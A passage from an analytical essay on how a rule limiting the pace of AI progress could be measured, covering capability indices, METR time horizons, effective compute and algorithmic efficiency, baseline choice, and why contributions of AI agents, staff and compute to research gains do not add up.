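However, doublings are not all equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in this easy range. If the baseline period includes that range, the normal rate of progress will look too fast and the gain threshold will be set too high.

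Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But according to the essay on y-axes, this follows from the choice of a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves could fit the benchmark results about as well and would space the models differently. The broad trend would stay much the same, as the essay notes, but comparisons between neighbouring models would change, and a yearly limit depends on those comparisons.

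A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models current at the time. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The index corrects for this only if every benchmark follows a curve with the same basic shape. If they don't, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the benchmarks. The essay suggests that METR's horizon may share this flaw, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

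No one has shown that any of these scales has equal intervals. A rule can still use index points or doublings if it names a particular scale and number, such as 15 points a year on a specified version of the ECI. Such a limit would be a convention, like a speed limit, and would not depend on each point representing the same amount of intelligence. But the drafters could no longer defend it simply as the point at which progress doubles.

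### General or dangerous abilities

Anthropic's threshold concerns general ability. A rule could instead count only gains in dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping to make weapons or doing AI research. Developers could then improve translation or medical advice as fast as they liked. The rule would also cover specialised models that a general index misses. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index, the ECI, despite being very capable in its field.

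Some of the measures needed for a narrower rule exist. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, and METR's tasks resemble the work of AI laboratories. Todd considers agentic coding more important than general ability for starting a feedback loop. But a narrower scale uses fewer tests, so each new benchmark or lucky result shifts it more.

It also makes more sense to limit the level of many dangerous abilities than the rate at which they improve. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it hardly matters how quickly the model acquired that ability or whether AI agents helped to build the model. A limit on the rate gives people time to test each generation of models and adapt to it, and whether they have enough time depends on how fast models improve across the board. General ability is therefore the better choice for a gain threshold, as long as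 separate limits cover the dangerous abilities.

### What well-specified tasks leave out

Even a general scale measures only the abilities that its tests cover. METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas real jobs depend on earlier conversations, knowledge of an existing project and cooperation with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

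The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

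A gain threshold would therefore overstate the jump if scores on checkable tasks rose twice as fast while models remained poor at deciding what to research. If models became much better at choosing research directions but their scores on checkable tasks barely rose, the threshold would miss the improvement until it led to a better generation of models.

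## Effective compute and what it can separate

Training compute has the equal intervals that capability scales lack: a run of 2 × 10^25 operations uses exactly twice as much as a run of 10^25. Effective compute measures a model's ability in these units. It is the amount of training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match the model. If C is the training compute a developer used and A is the algorithmic efficiency of its method relative to the reference, effective compute is

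$$E = A \times C$$

For example, a developer that spends 10^25 operations on a method four times as efficient as the reference gets an effective compute of 4 × 10^25. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add up:

$$\text{growth in } \log E = \text{growth in } \log A + \text{growth in } \log C$$

Effective compute is useful for a gain threshold because a regulator could subtract the growth in training compute, which is fairly easy to count, leaving the part that came from better methods.

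The choice of capability scale also matters less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes capability as F(A × C), where F can be almost any smooth function. An index and a time horizon may give different sizes for the same jump, but a researcher estimating A only needs to find two models with the same score and compare their training compute. Treating every doubling of effective compute as the same amount of progress is still a convention.

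### Estimating efficiency from published models

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If an old method needs 8 × 10^23 operations to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10^23, A has risen fourfold. Capability is often measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

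The cleanest way to compare two methods is to train models with both, but this is expensive at the scale of frontier models. Researchers outside the companies mostly work from published results instead. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the amount of training text D. In simplified form:

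$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a constant percentage each year even if the real ones stay the same, so a small model from 2020 can match a larger one from 2015. Fitting the formula to the data gives the two growth rates. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates together give a growth rate for A.

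The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means that efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, the figure Anthropic used in version 2.2 of its policy. The confidence interval corresponds to growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to cover 2014 to 2023. Over that period, better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute and actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in training compute accounts for 58% of the total. In a separate calculation, they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors, and attributed 60–95% of performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

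These are historical estimates for pre-training alone. The method is poorly suited to enforcing a yearly limit because, as Ho and colleagues warn, it can't give reliable figures for short periods. They tried to detect a change of pace by comparing progress before and after several cutoff years, but found a pronounced difference only for 2017 and described the test as statistically underpowered. A gain threshold depends on detecting such a change within about a year.

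Bigger models and better methods also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho later acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the approach assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could cut the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the estimate.

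### Efficiency depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed one modern component at a time to see how much more compute the model needed without it. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced.

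At small scale, most of the gain was missing. Together, all the changes tested made a modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements overlapped. But moving from an LSTM to a transformer saved much more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of an estimated total gain of 3,360-fold.

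Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations. The 2023 figure is extrapolated to about 10^22, so the exact multiples are unreliable. But the experiments themselves show that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, A depends on the training compute and the reference method, so it is not a single number. They illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twofold, which is 0% growth, when measured against an ordinary transformer.

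Growth in A can therefore come from compute as well as from discoveries:

$$\text{growth in } \log A = \text{new methods at fixed } C + \text{larger } C \text{ with existing methods}$$

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary transformer at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that adopted the design at the smaller scale and then reached the larger scale only by buying chips would record a 3.6-fold rise in A. Under a naive rule, this rise would look like a burst of successful research.

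A rule can avoid most of this problem by using last year's best method as the reference and holding compute fixed. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 method would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. The company could instead use the 2026 method to train a smaller model with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 method would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

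A gain threshold should use the 2.5 figure, because it excludes the effect of the extra compute. The test would use a third as much compute as the company's new model did. Davidson guesses that companies report something closer to the 3.3 figure, but they don't publish the scaling curves needed to check this. Davidson expects the difference between the two figures to be small when companies measure progress every few months.

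### Estimates in 2026

Newer work has widened the range of estimates, which seemed to be converging early in 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources. The first came from Ho and colleagues, and the second from a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third came from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which divided the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices and got about threefold a year. But the price of running a finished model is different from the compute needed to train one, so the agreement may be partly luck.

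Ho's personal best guess, counting post-training as well, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identifies models that reached some capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, fits a trend for each level, and averages the trends with subjective weights. The result is about 60-fold a year, which means the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability halves every two months. This catch-up rate may be faster than progress at the frontier.

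Experiments give much lower figures. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates efficiency gains of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Both experiments leave out secret methods and post-training, and Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, a scale too small for some improvements to have much effect.

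Companies could measure the growth of their own algorithmic efficiency far better than this. Cunningham and colleagues list that growth among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

### What doubling the rate requires

In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold gain.

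If training compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the total gain to reach 81-fold. That equals three years of normal efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. The compute needed for a given ability would halve every two and a half months instead of every seven and a half. Doubling the overall rate of progress therefore requires tripling the rate of efficiency gains, because compute accounts for half of normal progress and has not sped up.

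In general, if compute keeps growing at its old pace, the required acceleration in efficiency is

$$2 + \frac{\text{normal growth in } \log C}{\text{normal growth in } \log A}$$

Cotra estimates that efficiency would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which is consistent with compute normally contributing 50% to 100% as much as better methods. Researchers would need an even larger speedup, because they also depend on compute for experiments.

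The same 81-fold gain could come from a 27-fold increase in compute and an ordinary threefold gain in efficiency. Effective compute can separate these two cases, but a capability index alone can't.

The required gain depends heavily on the baseline. The table keeps compute growth at threefold a year and uses four efficiency rates from the estimates above.

| Normal yearly efficiency gain | Normal yearly growth in effective compute | Growth at double the rate | Efficiency gain needed | Acceleration in efficiency |
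|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 23-fold | 7.7-fold | 4.3 times |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | 27-fold | 3 times |
| 10-fold | 30-fold | 900-fold | 300-fold | 2.5 times |
| 60-fold | 180-fold | 32,400-fold | 10,800-fold | 2.3 times |

A developer whose efficiency rose 30-fold in a year would cross the threshold if the normal gain is threefold and fall far short if it is tenfold. Whoever applies the rule would have to measure the baseline and the current year by the same procedure, because taking the baseline from one paper and the current rate from a company's internal tests could produce almost any answer.

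### Data, post-training and thinking time

Algorithmic efficiency includes anything that improves a model without adding training operations, and much of that has little to do with algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data accounts for most of the measured gains. Patel and Han's small-scale experiment supports this. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better training recipes raised it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

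Some of this data comes from AI and some from people. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Ho. If new training examples halve the compute a company's next model needs, A doubles whether the company paid thousands of specialists to write them or used its existing models. A gain threshold is supposed to treat these cases differently.

Distillation distorts the calculation further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small student model which kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the training compute. The apparent gain of over thirtyfold leaves out the teacher's compute. It is also of limited use at the frontier, because distillation reduces the compute needed to match the teacher but doesn't by itself let a company surpass its best model with the same compute. A rule would have to state whether the teacher's training compute counts and, if so,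 how to divide it among several students.

Companies publish so little about the compute they spend on post-training that outsiders can't work out a growth trend. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit based on pretraining loss would miss this stage entirely. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. A rule that measured A by pretraining loss would have recorded almost no progress between the two models.

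Measuring A by benchmark scores again counts gains from post-training, but it also counts gains from compute used at answer time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about ten times more pre-training compute. These models also cost much more to run, which C leaves out. Suppose a developer lets the same model think for ten times as long, and its score rises to a level that would once have taken four times the training compute. Measured A has quadrupled, though the developer has only used more compute at answer time. To prevent this, a rule could fix the number of operations a model may use per question, or require developers to report results at several compute budgets.

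### Who found the better methods

A rise in A can come from human researchers, AI agents, more experiments or bought data, and effective compute can't separate these sources. OpenAI's recent progress illustrates this limit. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

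AI agents might have caused this. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous forum post, offers a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In about March 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and then used the extra compute it had acquired in the meantime. The post presents this as the explanation that others must improve on, without claiming that it is definitely true.

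Effective compute would help with part of this dispute. Loss reflects methods and compute together, so if OpenAI published the training compute of each model, anyone could subtract the growth in C and see whether methods had improved unusually fast. But two years of saved-up human research and six months of work by AI agents could produce the same rise in A. Telling them apart would require records of who found each improvement and when.

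Subtracting training compute also does not remove the whole effect of having more chips. Researchers use compute to test ideas, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic progress as driven by experiment compute alone. This is a deliberate simplification, but if it is even partly right, A will grow faster at a company that doubles its chips, even if its staff and agents stay the same.

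Better research can also make C larger. Patel and Han argue that many improvements to model design were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing failures when a run used many more chips. If AI agents fix such a failure and the company can then train on twice as many chips, the benefit appears as growth in training compute. Subtracting C would remove a gain that AI assistance made possible.

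### Rules that effective compute can support

Effective compute is good enough for a limit on the total pace of progress, such as the 1,000-fold yearly figure in Anthropic's old policy, because such a limit doesn't require working out how much of the progress came from AI. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has similarly proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee's reply that loss is a much better guide than compute alone, because so much of the acceleration comes from efficiency. However, Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

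Effective compute can also support a limit on efficiency gains. Developers could buy as many chips as they liked but could not improve their methods by more than, say, tenfold a year. To measure the improvement, a developer would apply its new method at last year's scale and compare the result with that of last year's method, using the same tests and the same budget for thinking time. This limit is closer to the purpose of a gain threshold, but it would restrict human discoveries as much as those made with AI, so a team could break the rule without using AI at all.

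Effective compute can sometimes show that a developer has stayed within a limit on the gain attributable to AI research assistance, but it can't show that the developer has exceeded one. A developer's methods would not have become worse without AI, so AI can't account for more than the whole rise in efficiency (A). If the limit is tenfold and efficiency rose sixfold, the developer has complied as far as training methods are concerned, whoever found the improvements. If efficiency rose 27-fold, compliance depends on what people would have achieved without AI, which effective compute doesn't measure. If they would have achieved a threefold rise, AI accounts for the remaining factor of 9, which is within the limit. If they would have achieved only a twofold rise, AI accounts for a factor of 13.5, which exceeds it.

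## Setting the normal rate of progress

An analyst can tell a jump from ordinary improvement by comparing slopes. The analyst plots models' scores against their release dates, fits one straight line to an earlier period and another to a recent one, and divides the recent slope by the earlier one. The result is the progress multiplier:

$$\text{progress multiplier} = \frac{\text{current points per year}}{\text{baseline points per year}}$$

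A rule might call progress abnormal once the multiplier reaches 2. This works even on a scale with arbitrary units, because stretching the scale would multiply both slopes by the same factor. Epoch AI therefore treats absolute slopes on its capability index as meaningless, but treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

However, the multiplier depends as much on the baseline as on current progress. Suppose a developer's models now gain 24 index points a year, an invented figure. That is three times the normal rate if the baseline is 8 points a year, but only 1.6 times if it is 15. A twofold limit would stop the developer under the first baseline, while under the second its models could gain another 6 points a year before reaching the limit. Both baselines are realistic, because they are close to Epoch AI's estimates of the pace before and after early 2024.

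### The faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The analysts kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they came out. They fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for it, and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast.

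The analysts repeated the fit on random resamples of the data to see how much these figures depended on particular models. The two-line model beat a single line in 80–90% of the resamples, depending on the test, so the acceleration is fairly secure. Its size is uncertain, with a 90% interval for the ratio of 1.3 to 3.1. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

The baseline's start date also matters a great deal. In the same data, the best score rose by about 17 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. A baseline that starts at GPT-4 leaves out the rapid gains and gives a much lower normal rate. However, Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

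In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI started this analysis at GPT-4 and fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line rises by about 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4, a ratio of 2.2. Epoch AI has therefore published one ratio below 2 and one above it, using the same index.

The two lines in the September analysis don't have to meet. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already nearly 5 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Part of the change was a single step up, and a method that forces the lines to meet must represent that step as a change in slope. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

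*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about METR's time horizons, notes that the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024, too early for reasoning models to have caused it. A step in September could make the faster trend appear to start that early, but the post adds that several models without built-in reasoning also lie on it.

There may have been no break at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of four measures (the capability index, METR's time horizon and a maths index), progress had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain. If progress accelerated smoothly, its rate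 was always changing, and the "normal" rate depends on which date the drafters pick.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code. A single straight line fitted those results best, although only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and maths, where companies can easily use reinforcement learning, so the normal rate for other kinds of work may be lower and may not have changed in 2024.

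### Whose models count

The best score in the industry comes from whichever company is ahead, so tracking it can miss changes in the other companies' progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread still active in late 2026, separated the trends by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI led the field, so the industry's best score also began rising faster. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the two doublings did not combine to quadruple the industry's pace.

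nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit Anthropic's speedup to coding agents when nobody had credited them with OpenAI's. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. Timing alone can't settle this, because agents had also become much better by late 2025. But the question exposes a weakness in judging a company against its own past: a company that adopts its rivals' methods late will appear to accelerate abnormally.

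Judging the whole industry has the opposite weakness, because a company well behind the leader could triple its pace with AI assistance without changing the industry's best score. The choice has a large effect on the result. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times when it included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

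A rule for individual companies should therefore use each company's own trend but check it against the industry's. When a company's pace doubles, catching up with rivals is the more likely explanation if the faster pace ends once the company draws level, but it can't explain a faster pace that continues after the company takes the lead.

The drafters also have to decide whether unreleased models count. Companies often finish a model well before releasing it, and mixing completion dates with release dates can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year and releases each model three months after finishing it. If an inspector dates last year's model by its release and this year's by its completion, a full year's gain appears to have taken nine months, and the multiplier is 1.33 instead of 1. Counting only public models avoids this error, but it could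 miss a real acceleration if the company keeps its best models for internal use.

For Anthropic, the gap between public and internal models may be small. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways, including with public models only. Two unreleased models differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

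Pretraining loss is another possible baseline. In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, so outsiders can now compare the two companies' trends.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it scored well above the company's earlier trend on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, explains that the company tested for an acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope after that point by the slope before it.

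The measured increase in the rate of progress depended on where Anthropic put the split. With the split at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the split at Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. The higher figure would mean that Anthropic made over eight months of progress, at the earlier rate, in two months. But the later rate was measured over only those two months, so a single high score could determine most of it.

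Todd reads the jump as about six months of progress in two months and considers four explanations. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up on abilities where it had lagged. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. Third, models might have begun to learn general skills that make long tasks much easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large, and the productivity gains that staff reported from Opus 4.6 were too small to explain the jump. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

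A much larger model can bring progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and then a huge training run adds 10 points in two months, a rate of 60 points a year. The company can't increase compute so sharply again, and its models gain only 5 points in the next ten months. A regulator who measured after two months would find that the rate of progress had quadrupled, but the gain over the full year would be the normal 15 points.

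Later releases gave mixed evidence. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored on Anthropic's old trend line. Outsiders converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's scale to compare it with other companies' models, and found it roughly on the industry's trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5 on Epoch AI's public index, close to the trend value of 162.0. This agreement is partly expected, because Epoch AI used Fable 5 to fit the line. By mid-August the trend line had risen to 164.5, but no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5's score.

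On Anthropic's index, a lasting change became more plausible as more models arrived. dprkay notes that METR's November assessment argues against a one-off jump as the whole explanation, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If that fit is right, someone who fitted only a change of slope would count part of the jump as lasting acceleration. A rule should therefore require the analyst to test for a jump as well as a change of slope, and should fix the method for choosing the breakpoint before the new scores arrive.

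### Baselines that already include AI assistance

A baseline should describe progress without much AI research assistance, but recent progress already includes some. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive by spring 2026. Todd calculates that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. A baseline from that spring would then be about 20% too high, and double that baseline would be about 2.4 times the pace without AI. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which the company estimated would speed up progress less than twofold. If the speedup were close to twofold, a developer could reach nearly four times the pace without AI before crossing a limit set at double the baseline.

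An analyst could correct the baseline by dividing it by the estimated speedup from AI assistance. If progress was 18 points a year and AI assistance had made it 1.2 times as fast, the corrected baseline would be 15 points a year. But the analyst would have to solve the attribution problem for past years before applying the rule to the present one, and the records for past years are probably worse.

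A baseline from earlier years would exclude most of the AI assistance, but it would measure progress in a different technology. Before late 2024, frontier companies had no reasoning models and used far less reinforcement learning. If a rule allowed progress up to twice the rate of those years, the change of technique alone would account for most of the allowed increase. Epoch AI's first estimate was that progress was already 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before.

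The best compromise is probably the period from early 2024 to late 2025, when companies were adopting the newer techniques but agents were still much weaker. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline for Anthropic. However, this period is short, and only seven reasoning models set a new record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and October 2025, so the normal rate would be estimated from very few data points.

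### Fixed, rolling and best-past-stretch baselines

A fixed baseline uses the same period every year, as OpenAI does with 2024. Developers know the limit in advance and can't raise it by speeding up, and gradual accelerations add up until they cross it. But the baseline becomes outdated. If new chips or a human discovery permanently raise the pace, a developer may stay over the limit for years, and the rule will then depend entirely on its attribution test.

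A rolling baseline uses the most recent years instead. It adjusts to new technology, and it suits a rule meant to protect people from sudden change, since they have had some time to adapt to last year's pace. But it can miss a large acceleration that happens gradually. Suppose progress starts at 10 points a year and the rate rises by 40% annually:

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with the starting rate |
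|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 14 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 19.6 | 1.4 times | 1.96 times |
| 3 | 27.4 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |

If progress kept growing at this rate, a twofold limit that compares each year only with the one before would never apply. With a fixed baseline, the limit would apply in the third year. Averaging over the previous three years is still not enough, because each year's progress would always be about 1.9 times that average. The average would have to cover four years for the figure to exceed 2.

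The third option is to use the rate from the fastest past period, as Anthropic does when that is higher than the rate it expects without AI. Progress has always been uneven, and with this baseline, a return to a pace that people achieved without AI doesn't count as abnormal. However, the highest of several noisy estimates is often the one with the largest upward error. If the true rate was always 10 but the estimates for three periods were 8, 9 and 13, the baseline would be 13. Anthropic requires at least three model generations, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

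The fastest stretch may also have been temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that time horizons grew so quickly in 2024 and 2025 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, companies can't keep scaling it up that quickly. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though as of June 2026 Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models was still roughly a straight line. If the unassisted pace fell from 15 points a year to 8, AI assistance could triple it to 24 without the developer reaching a limit of 30.

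The best past period that Anthropic uses for comparison must also be free of significant AI contributions. Once AI contributes significantly every year, no new period can qualify, so the historical rate becomes a fixed baseline, which will tend to become outdated.

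## Why the contributions of AI, people and compute do not add up

A progress multiplier of 2 means that a developer's models are improving twice as fast as before, whatever the cause. Developers have been adding AI agents, staff and chips at the same time. Because these causes work together, the share of the gain attributed to each depends on the method of calculation, and the shares can easily total more than 100%. There is therefore no single figure for AI's share, such as 50%, to compare with the threshold.

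### Two causes that each account for most of a gain

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let Y be research output, meaning how fast a developer improves its training methods. Let L be research labour, which includes the work of both people and AI agents, and let K be the compute available for experiments. A simple production function is

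$$Y = \sqrt{L \times K}$$

At first L and K are both 1, so Y is 1. The developer then adopts agents that do three times as much work as its staff, which raises L to 4, and buys enough chips to raise K to 4. Output rises to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 3.

Without the agents, output would have been √(1 × 4) = 2. Removing them therefore loses 2 of the 3 units gained, or 67%. Without the new chips, output would have been √(4 × 1) = 2, so removing the chips also loses 67%. The two contributions add up to 133% of the gain.

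Agents alone would have raised output by 1, and so would chips alone, but together they raise it by 3. The extra unit exists only because the developer has both more ideas and more compute to test them. Removing either the agents or the chips loses that unit, so adding the two losses counts it twice and gives 4 instead of 3.

The overlap is larger if the production function is the harmonic mean:

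$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{K}}$$

Output still rises from 1 to 4 when both inputs do. If only one input rises, output is 2 / (1 + ¼) = 1.6. Removing either increase now lowers output by 2.4, which is 80% of the 3-unit gain, so the two contributions add up to 160%.

Both formulas belong to the family of constant-elasticity functions:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

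Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula is the harmonic mean. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches √(LK), a Cobb–Douglas function.

Two inputs are complementary when more of one makes the other more useful. Labour and compute are complementary in both examples. When σ is below 1, they are strong complements, and a shortage of one caps what the other can achieve.

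| Elasticity (σ) | Production function | Output if only one input rises to 4 | Gain lost by removing either increase | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Average of L and K | 2.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | √(LK) | 2 | 67% | 133% |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 80% | 160% |
| 0 | Smaller of L and K | 1 | 100% | 200% |

The contributions add up to 100% only in the first row, where a developer with enough researchers could do without experiments altogether.

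Separate contributions can also add up to less than their joint contribution. Suppose agents supply only two of the three extra units of labour in the √(LK) example, and new staff doing the same kind of work supply the third. Removing the agents leaves an output of √(2 × 4) = 2.83 and loses 39% of the gain. Removing the new staff leaves √(3 × 4) = 3.46 and loses 18%. The two losses total 57%, but removing both groups loses 67%, because each group partly makes up for the absence of the other.

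### Bricks, mortar and genes

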